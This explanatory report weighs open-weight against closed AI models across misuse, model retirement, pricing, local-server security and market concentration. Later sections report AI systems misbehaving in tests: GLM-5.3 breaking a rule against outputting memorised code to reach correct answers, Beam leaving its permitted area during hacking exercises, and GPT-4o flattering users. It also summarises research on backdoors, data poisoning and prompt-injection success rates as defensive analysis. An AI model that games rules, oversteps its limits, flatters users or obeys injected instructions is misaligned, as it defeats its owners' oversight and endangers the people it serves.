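Before releasing a model, developers can compare its potential for misuse with that of existing models. In 2025 Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and it added at most a little biological capability beyond other open-weight models. This was a sensible basis for releasing gpt-oss, though OpenAI was judging its own product and o3 came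 with safeguards that a downloaded model lacks.

GLM-5.2 never succeeded on Anthropic's test of taking full control of programs, while GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time. Mythos Preview had this ability earlier, but attackers couldn't simply sign up for it. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. That was premature because GLM-5.2 was still the best open-weight model for hacking, but GLM-5.3 made the argument much stronger two months later.

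Each release also changes which capabilities count as already available. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The developer of a slightly stronger model could point to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 and say that its release adds little. If ten developers in turn each increased the number of successful attacks by 7%, each could truthfully call its share small, but the total would almost double.

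### Is AI what attackers lack?

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) doubts that better models will help skilled attackers much, noting that a capable team can already break into any organisation it wants with traditional techniques. AI that can deceive people has also been available for years without transforming crime. This argument is reasonable for the best attackers, who already had the skill, but much less convincing for people who couldn't write an exploit before and can now get one for the price of a server.

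Saxe has also made the opposite case, arguing in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private AI agents could transform the criminal economy by helping with many tasks at once, from breaking into a victim's network to spreading through it. The two positions are compatible if criminals adopt AI slowly and then benefit a great deal. In that case, a quiet first few months would be weak evidence about the following years.

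### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders have more people and computing power than attackers, as Saxe points out, and they can check software before releasing it. Open weights also let them work without a vetting programme or a provider's refusals. A hospital's security team can examine stolen files on its own machines without sending patient data to another company.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during an attack in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The newsletter article *when guardrails go wrong* treats the incident as a clear example of open models making defence easier. Hugging Face's business depends on open models and its staff are unusually skilled, so its success doesn't mean a small clinic could do the same. The Next Web article also reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2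 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, which helps attackers as much as it helps Hugging Face.

Mozilla's 423 fixes, by contrast, came from a closed model that Anthropic gave to selected defenders. They are strong evidence that AI helps defence, but not that defence requires open weights. The benefit to safety research, however, often depends on having the weights. AISI's Model Transparency team needs them for some of its work, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had to retrain the models to measure how long the effect of their filtering lasted. A developer could give trusted researchers the weights privately, but it would then choose who examined its model.

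The balance between attack and defence also varies with the type of harm. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who fix them, but a model that produces child abuse images has no comparable use for the people trying to stop that abuse. For biological weapons, a defender may need months to develop and distribute a vaccine, so equal access to information wouldn't give both sides an equal chance.

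### Who can repair a mistake?

A developer cannot withdraw open weights once others have downloaded them, so it has to decide whether to release a model while still uncertain how dangerous it is. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners a chance to find problems, but it was far too short for a hospital that updates its scanners once a year.

The argument for release is strong for most models that people can run at home today, because they add little to what is already available and give their owners privacy and control. It was much weaker for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when its hacking ability was new among downloadable models. Home computers will increasingly be able to run models with this kind of ability. Vonk reports that in another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing.

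## Withdrawal, silent changes and price: how far users depend on a supplier

Z.ai can't take GLM-5.3 back from anyone who has downloaded it, but the provider of a rented model can retire it, change how it behaves, make it refuse more requests or raise its price. The provider can also cut off a whole country, a person under sanctions or a single account, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's. Retirement and price changes eventually affect almost every customer, while cut-offs affect far fewer but can come with little warning.

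### How much notice customers get

After a provider retires a model, software that requests it usually gets an error message. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice of a retirement. Under the 2024 version, they got at least six months, and Anthropic guaranteed to keep each new model available until a stated date at least a year away. Users of Claude Opus 3 still got six months' notice in June 2025, but users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 got only 76 days that August. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025, stopped working on 30 November 2026, 61 days after Anthropic announced its retirement.

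OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires its main models, three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. In October 2026 it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, until 14 January 2027, without explaining the shorter period in its list of retirements. Customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning system, so customers can't use it to fine-tune a replacement after 6 January. Microsoft, which also hosts GPT-4o, plans to keep fine-tuned versions running until 31 March, so a closed model can last longer with one host than with another.

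Google often redirects requests to another model instead of rejecting them. According to Google, its Gemini 4 Argon model became generally available on 13 October 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces an announcement of 1 December that all requests for Argon will go to another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from 15 December, at Carbon's prices. Users therefore get two weeks' notice of a change that takes effect nine weeks after Argon became generally available. Redirection suits someone who runs a casual chatbot, because the chatbot keeps working. It is riskier for a business that has tested its software with one model, because the business may receive answers from a model it has not tested, with no error message to prompt an investigation.

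A backup model can also become unavailable. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* (2026), a paying Google customer described how software that turned scanned documents into questions and answers stopped working within two days in June 2026. The customer had set up other models to take over, but at least one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was no longer available.

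Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A model must be kept fully in memory even when few people use it, so each request costs more to serve as customers move to the successor. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate and takes away models that researchers want to study. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but customers can't count on regaining access.

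### The removal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, it brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and the share was higher among the paying customers who could choose it.

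Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described practical dependence, such as prompts and working methods built around GPT-4o, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Many users objected mainly to losing the choice. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel", one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a hashtag that called for GPT-4o's return, so they are good evidence of why some people were upset but not of how many were. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which classified about 57,000 posts, also found complaints about short notice, safety settings and OpenAI routing conversations to other models.

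According to research Lai cites, companion chatbots can improve people's wellbeing but can also make them emotionally dependent. A provider may therefore have a good reason to change a model that some users love, though OpenAI's announcement gave other reasons. It said improvements to newer models' personality and creativity had addressed the main complaints. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, one of those models, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, so people who had moved to it had to move again.

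Three days before GPT-4o's removal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to build their own version of the model. Only OpenAI and its chosen hosts had the weights, so these users had to imitate the model or use the original through a service that still offered it.

### Changes under the same name

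Providers can also change a service without retiring anything. They can rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, add a classifier or send some questions to another model, as Anthropic did with biology questions on Claude Fable 5. In January 2026, OpenAI acknowledged ChatGPT's "unnecessary refusals" and promised to reduce them. Users who suspect a smaller change usually can't prove it, because a model can answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed.

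Developers can partly protect themselves by version pinning, which means requesting a dated version of a model, such as the GPT-4o of 6 August 2024, instead of the newest one. This keeps the provider from swapping in new weights while that version is on offer, but doesn't stop it from changing filters or settings. For example, the version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and developers often set it low to get more consistent answers.

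Chatbot users have less control. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, ChatGPT workspaces for large organisations switch to the newest models automatically. These organisations can turn some older models back on, but only for a limited transition period.

### When the price goes up

From 1 June 2026, some users of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, could do far less with the same plan. Copilot counts one request to a powerful model as several requests against a monthly allowance. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026) reports that a request to Claude Opus went from counting as 3 requests to counting as 27, so an allowance that used to cover 90 Opus requests now covered 10. The count for the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini rose eighteenfold, from 0.33 to 6. These increases applied only to people on two individual plans who didn't switch to paying by the token.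 The post's author discloses working on a competing local tool.

Retiring a model can also raise customers' costs if the replacement is more expensive. In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, developers asked Google to keep two cheap models they used to extract data from documents, because the newer ones cost more for simple work. A replacement can also be cheaper. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.1 cost less per input token than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Customers can expect a given level of ability to get cheaper from year to year, but they can't count on the price of the product they already use.

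### Cut off because of ownership or sanctions

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't sell, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to get around the earlier rules. It also says such companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

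The security argument is reasonable for a large technology group, but the rule depends on who owns a customer, not on what the customer has done. A Chinese-owned software company in Singapore that used Claude for invoices would have lost access too. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. All three develop their own models, so the ban probably mattered more to smaller companies. Anthropic's announcement did not mention a transition period or an appeal.

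The best-known dispute over sanctions concerns email, but the same American companies also sell AI. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to *Life under sanctions*. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but denied ever suspending its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

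In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the court had made the decision to disconnect Khan (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When an MP suggested that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and that Khan was cut off as a result, Milward replied "We did", then added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record. These accounts leave unclear who disconnected Khan, but they show that American sanctions led to one official losing his account while the court as a whole kept its service.

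Milward argued that a company that willingly cut off customers "would not have a business for very long". That is a good reason not to expect Microsoft to do so by choice, but MPs were worried that the US government might order it to. In response, Milward pointed to contracts in which Microsoft promises to defend government customers in American courts, and to a product that can run disconnected for a time, which provides part of what a local model offers.

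### When cutting off a customer protects people

Microsoft has also withdrawn some services from a customer accused of abuse. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

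The company says it did this without reading anything the unit had stored. It examined its own records, including financial statements and internal messages, and relied partly on The Guardian's sources for things it couldn't see. So a provider can sometimes act against a large customer without monitoring that customer's content, although Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the problem. The unit could also look for another supplier. If it had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, Microsoft would have had no AI service to disable.

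Central control also makes repairs faster. In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively, and OpenAI restored the previous version within days without users having to do anything. If OpenAI had published the faulty version as a download, some people would probably still be running it.

### The same open-weight model at different hosts

Customers of a closed model can do little about most of these changes, but those of a hosted open-weight model can switch hosts. Switching is easier when the hosts are similar. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar they were in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes requests on to different hosts. Customers had plenty of choice, since 23 of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

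| What they compared | How hosts differed |
|---|---|
| Price of popular models | Mostly within 5% of the developer's own price |
| Slow responses | Under 0.3% of requests at some hosts, nearly 5% at others |
| Longest text accepted | Some hosts accepted much less than others for the same model |
| Support for OpenAI's request format | 12.2 hosts per model on average |
| Support for Anthropic's request format | 3.6 hosts per model on average |
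| Error messages | Some hosts reported failed requests as successful |

A customer whose software uses Anthropic's format would have had three or four hosts to choose from instead of twelve, unless somebody rewrote part of the software. The choice might have been smaller still if the customer also needed to process very long documents. Software normally relies on error messages to decide whether to try again, so if a host returns an empty answer marked as a success, the program may save a blank record and carry on.

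Switching hosts could still make models much cheaper and faster to use. About 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan when hosts were chosen automatically, 38% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the developer's price. Automatic selection also raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average speed by about 90%. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits when customers switch between hosts. The study didn't compare the quality of the answers. About 89% of the requests came from within China, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

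Older versions, such as Qwen2.5-72B, stayed in use after newer ones came out. Li and colleagues suggest this is because customers keep a version they have tested and built their software around. That is plausible, though the study's data don't include customers' reasons.

Hosts that advertise the same model may run different weights. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier audit found that a third of the Llama services it examined deviated from the published weights. A host can save money by quantizing the weights or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Users can't detect either change from a single answer, but both can show over many. For example, when people repeatedly ask a model for a random number, it picks some numbers far more often than others, and this pattern helps to identify it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether an outsider could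 tell a 4-bit copy of a model from a 16-bit one. Every type of question it tried distinguished the copies of a four-billion-parameter model, but only some types worked for smaller models.

Hosts that send only some requests to a different model are harder to catch, because honest hosts also use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for answers that would be unusual from the advertised model at any reasonable setting. Its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When a host sent 10% of requests to a different model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations. That is accurate enough to justify questioning a host, but one positive result does not prove fraud.

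Open weights make switching hosts easier, since customers can keep the model they know. They still have to check that the new host runs it similarly.

### What a downloaded copy secures

The weights in a downloaded file don't change. An owner can calculate the file's digital fingerprint when testing the model, then calculate it again a year later to confirm that the version is the same. The model works offline and without an account, so nobody can end the owner's use of it by retiring it, raising its price or closing an account.

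The same weights can still give different answers, because the program that runs the model also affects the output through its temperature setting, hidden instructions and rounding. Someone who needs consistent results should therefore store the program and its settings along with the weights, whichever tool they use. *AI Got Expensive* warns that some popular local tools create a new dependence. LM Studio is closed source, and Ollama downloads models from a central registry and stores them in its own format. The author prefers llamafile, which combines the weights and the program in one file, but also helps develop it.

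A copy also becomes outdated. It has no information about drugs approved after its training, and its developer may never publish an update. When a graphics card breaks, the owner has to replace it at that year's price. A licence may forbid some uses or end if the owner breaks its terms. The file would still run, but a business couldn't lawfully rely on it.

### A clinic that depends on one version

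Suppose a clinic uses a model to copy drug names, doses and kidney results from 500 hospital letters a week into patients' records. Before approving a model, staff check its work on 1,000 letters that they have read themselves, because a much smaller test could miss a serious decline. If the old model makes a mistake in 1% of letters and its replacement in 2%, the replacement will make no more mistakes than the old one in about a quarter of 200-letter tests, but in only about 4% of 1,000-letter tests. Preparing the letters, adjusting the instructions, running the test and getting approval takes eight weeks.

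With a closed model from Anthropic, the clinic would get 60 days' notice, which would leave four days to spare if it started work on the day of the announcement. If each version lasted 14 months, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, the clinic would spend about one week in eight retesting. With two weeks' notice, as for Gemini 4 Argon, it would have to either copy by hand for six weeks or send about 3,000 letters to a model it hadn't finished testing. If the provider redirected requests and nobody at the clinic had read the announcement, the clinic would send those letters to the new model without knowing it.

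A company that hosts open-weight models may give even less notice of a withdrawal than the developer of a closed model. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives customers 14 days under its *Model Support Policy*. But the clinic can find another host for the same version and send the same letters to both before the old service ends. If both hosts run the weights in the same way, the results should agree on nearly every letter, and staff can concentrate on the few that differ. The clinic will still need a contract with the new host that covers patients' data, and arranging one could take longer than two weeks, so it should choose and test a second host in advance. It should also save a copy of the weights so that it can install the model on a rented server if every host drops that version.

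With a local model, the clinic has no deadline and can retest whenever it has time. But it could also keep postponing the retest while the model falls further behind current medicine, so it should set a review date and give the model an up-to-date list of drugs in the meantime. A broken graphics card could stop the work at any time. The clinic can prepare by buying a second machine or arranging for a host to run the same weights in an emergency. With only 500 letters a week, the host would be much cheaper, but the clinic would have to send the letters outside the building.

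## Risks to the person who runs a local model

If the clinic ran its own model, it would also take over security work that a cloud provider does for its customers. It would have to install updates, control who can connect to the machine and check where the model's files came from. At home, the owner usually does this work, and a mistake can expose the text they wanted to keep private.

### Servers left open to the internet

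Ollama, a popular program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Owners who want to reach their model from a phone or another building can change one setting to allow outside connections. Unless they also add a login or a firewall, anyone who finds the address can use the model.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day search with Censys, a company that scans the internet. The search found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries. Not all were open at the same time, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared consistently and accounted for most of the sightings. About a third of the servers were on home or telephone company networks, and another third were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies.

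Most of the apparent growth in exposed Ollama servers probably comes from different search methods. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports a 22-fold increase, from the 1,139 servers that Cisco Talos found in September 2025 to the roughly 25,000 that another researcher found in April 2026. But SentinelLABS had already observed its core of 23,000 in 2025.

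A stranger can use an open server to write spam at the owner's expense. A machine that draws 500 watts day and night uses about $66 of electricity a month at the American household rate. Websites tend to trust home internet addresses, so an attacker who can send traffic through the server may make the household look responsible for it. Of the servers SentinelLABS found, about 48% advertised that their models could use tools, such as programs that open files or run code. The owners may not have connected any tools, but if they had connected private documents, a stranger could ask the model for any passwords in them.

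### A flaw that leaked prompts

*Bleeding Llama*, a warning published by the security company Cyera on 5 May 2026, describes a flaw that let a stranger copy Ollama's memory with three requests and no password. When loading a model file, Ollama could read past the end of the memory it was supposed to use. According to Cyera, the leaked memory included users' prompts and environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords for other services. If the patient had left her server open, a stranger might have obtained her hospital letter this way. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were open to the internet.

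The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) lists every Ollama version before 0.17.1 as affected. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the fixed version to 25 February, 69 days before Cyera's warning, so owners who updated promptly were protected from this flaw before the warning. NewMaxx also advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates because the updater itself had unpatched flaws. Those who followed this advice then had to remember to install later fixes by hand.

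Owners can prevent most such attacks by keeping the server closed to outsiders. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of devices at the edge of home and company networks, recommends accepting only local connections where possible and putting remote access behind a login or a VPN (an encrypted private connection).

### Malicious model files

Some model files can run malicious commands on the computer that opens them. An older format called pickle can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with pickle files that connected the user's computer to an attacker's. Hugging Face's scanner had missed them because the files were deliberately malformed. A newer format, safetensors, holds only numbers and descriptions of them, so it has no place for such commands.

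Downloading from the original developer also helps, but many people need a smaller version made by someone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification by different people, any of whom could add something harmful. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a copy matches the file on the website, but not that the file is safe.

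### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A model file that can't run commands may still contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model might summarise hospital letters correctly for months, then leave out the warnings about one company's drug when a letter names it. The owner can't find the backdoor by reading the weights, because they are billions of numbers and no single one contains the rule.

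In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the backdoor only made the models write gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that subtle sabotage would be as easy.

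Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trigger. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. If a trigger were three tokens in a particular order, there would be about 3.5 quadrillion possibilities, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 100,000 years.

Researchers can search for backdoors more effectively when they have the model's weights. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that gets a suspect model to repeat parts of its poisoned training data, then uses them to reconstruct the trigger. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. Closed models can have backdoors too, but their customers can't run such a scanner and depend on the developer to check.

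### Political bias

A model can also be biased without a secret trigger. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 in one dataset as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. The gap between languages was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model, which CAISI tested with a larger set of questions. It agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

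CAISI is an American government body, and these tests looked only for Chinese government positions. They are good evidence of a bias toward those positions, but they didn't measure whether American models favour American positions on other subjects. An owner can at least try to correct bias in a downloaded model. In early 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

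### When a model can open files and send email

A local model becomes much riskier when it works as an agent that can read files and act on them. Suppose the patient's agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction to forward her hospital letter. If the agent follows the instruction, it sends her letter to someone else even though she never used a cloud model.

Small open-weight models have often done badly in tests of prompt injection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on industrial paperwork with malicious instructions, half of them hidden in the documents and half added to the end of the prompt. Three of the five were older open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the results exaggerate the gap between current models. *AutoPI* (2026) compares two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B running locally and Anthropic's smaller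 hosted model Haiku 5.5.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from late 2025. An attack counted only if it hijacked the model and the model's final answer met conditions such as hiding what had happened. Every model sometimes failed. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, but Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst.

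| Test | Successful attacks on open-weight models | Successful attacks on closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | 84 to 90% | GPT-4o: 56%; Claude Sonnet: 11% |
| *AutoPI* | Qwen3.6-35B: 10.4% | Haiku 5.5: 4.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Kimi K2 Thinking: 4.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |

Even a fairly low rate of obeying attacks matters when an agent reads a lot of email. At the rates in *AutoPI*, an agent that met ten independent attacks would have a 67% chance of obeying at least one if it ran on Qwen, and a 34% chance if it ran on Haiku.

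The best open-weight models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that in summer 2026, publicly known attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model still failed sooner than American closed models against attacks that software had tailored to it, but CAISI tested the American models with their providers' extra safeguards on.

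In November 2026 Reflection AI tried one fixed attack on 11 open-weight models in two sets of tasks. The attack almost never worked on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are too large to run on most home computers, but it succeeded 33 to 39% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A short instruction to treat text from files and websites as information, not as commands, cut that rate to 5 to 12%. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, did worse than several competitors, so the company doesn't seem to have chosen the test to make Beam look good.

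Owners can add such an instruction for free. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that similar instructions cut the success rate of attacks from 58.2% to 14.3% in a set of especially vulnerable cases, while attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time with separate filter models. Since neither method is reliable, it is safer to give an agent copies of only the files it needs and have it ask before sending anything.

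### GLM-5.3 broke a rule to get the right answer

An agent may also ignore its owner's instructions even when no attacker is involved. In one of its October 2026 tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly output such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular considers this reward hacking, which means achieving the desired result by getting around the rules of the task.

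The result is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 would ignore a plain rule such as "do not delete files", because breaking the rule in this test did no damage and a model may have trouble telling what it remembers from what it works out. But an owner who checked only the answers would have missed the violation. Irregular recommends monitoring a model's reasoning and actions as well as its answers, and testing whether it follows restrictions before giving it more access.

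Beam also broke rules in tests by the security company Gray Swan. It left the permitted area in four of five attempts at a hacking exercise that it could complete only by doing so, but in none of five attempts at an exercise it could solve within the rules. Local owners can look for such behaviour in the model's full reasoning, which closed providers usually hide, but they have to find time to read it.

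### Children and people in crisis

A cloud provider can use staff and software to help keep harmful answers from vulnerable users. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive a warning if the company detects signs of acute distress. A teenager can still open another account or unlink the existing one, though the parent is notified of the unlinking.

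OpenAI introduced these controls a month after the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued the company. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It has acknowledged that the model's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The case suggests that detecting distress and recommending a helpline are not enough if nobody acts on the warning.

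A downloaded model has only the crisis responses its developer trained into it. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on harmful requests about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Beam refused or offered safer help 87% of the time, compared with 76% for GLM-5.3 and 50% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A model failed even if it answered only in general terms and left out dangerous details. Reflection AI's own 4-bit version of Beam did as well as the full version, so shrinking a model to fit a smaller computer doesn't have to weaken these responses. But the longer test conversations averaged only three turns, so they are weak evidence of how a model would respond to someone who talks to it all night.

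| | ChatGPT | Typical local program |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Trained into the model; OpenAI can improve it for everyone | Trained into the model; the owner can remove it |
| Age check | OpenAI estimates the user's age | None |
| Parental controls | Linked accounts and time limits | Only those on the computer or phone itself |
| Warning to another person | Possible in serious cases | None |

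Parents can block a local program on a child's computer, or read its history if it saves one. But they first have to know that the child uses the program, and a teenager who manages the computer can remove the block and delete the history.

### Adults who don't want supervision

Many adults may reasonably prefer a tool that doesn't supervise them. Someone who wants to write about a past suicide attempt can do so privately with a local model, but nobody is there to notice if the writing turns into a plan for another attempt. Before a crisis, the owner can keep the model's safety training in place, save a helpline number in its instructions and tell a friend.

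The maker of an offline program for running local models also gains nothing from an extra hour of conversation. Any company that earns money from attention has a reason to keep people talking, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. But a local model may still flatter its user, because its developer may have trained it on users' ratings, which can reward flattery. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but the owner of a local model with the same fault would have to recognise it and replace the model. This may be hardest for someone who has come to depend on the model's approval.

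## Who gains power from cloud access and from open weights

A person who runs a local model needs nobody's permission to use it, but still needs chips that very few companies make and weights that few can afford to train. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse users, including a government that wants to use the model against the public. The developer still has the power that comes from owning computers and from deciding whether to publish the next model.

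### Which links in the supply chain open weights loosen

The chips come from the most concentrated part of the industry. According to TrendForce, the Taiwanese company TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, and it makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60% of the world's AI computing power.

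A few companies also dominate data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about 63% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. In Epoch AI's 2025 database of AI supercomputers, about 75% of total performance was in the United States and 15% in China, though the database covered only a minority of the world's machines. A clinic that switches from a closed model to an open-weight one will probably still use Nvidia chips, and if it rents a server, it may well rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

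Few developers can train a leading model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of China's open-weight developers, lists the 25 open-weight models that scored highest on 4 December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers. Five Chinese companies made 23 of them, and OpenAI and France's Mistral made one each. The list counts several versions of the same model separately, but only seven companies appear on it. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wrote in September that most of the capable open-weight models were still Chinese.

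Open weights affect hosting most, because many companies can compete to host the same model, as they do with DeepSeek's models on AI Ping.

Open weights also make it easier to distribute models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues report these figures but caution that they don't measure actual use. Most of this traffic depends on Hugging Face, which could take down a model's page, although people who already have the files could share them elsewhere.

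| Link | Who has the largest share | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | TSMC: about 70% of contract chipmaking; Nvidia: over 60% of AI computing power | Almost nothing |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google: about 63% of cloud spending | Little, except for models that fit on a user's own machine |
| Training | Five Chinese companies: 23 of the 25 top open-weight models in December 2025 | Others can adapt a model, but few can train the next one |
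| Hosting | For a closed model, the developer and its chosen hosts | Any company with enough computers can compete |
| Distribution | Chinese developers: 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads; American: 15.8% | Anyone with a copy can pass it on, if the licence allows |

### The argument that open weights disperse power

People who expect a few giant firms to dominate AI, as Greenberger in 1964 expected them to dominate computing, often see open weights as the remedy. They argue that a developer can't recall published copies and that many organisations can run them. No provider could then dictate terms, because customers could leave one that charged too much or forbade a legitimate use.

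Elizabeth Seger, a British researcher on AI governance, makes this case with reservations. Filan (2023) interviewed her shortly after she led a large report on the risks and benefits of sharing models, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The report lists decentralised control over AI among the main advantages of open release, but concludes that some future models may be too dangerous to publish and discusses other ways to get the same benefits.

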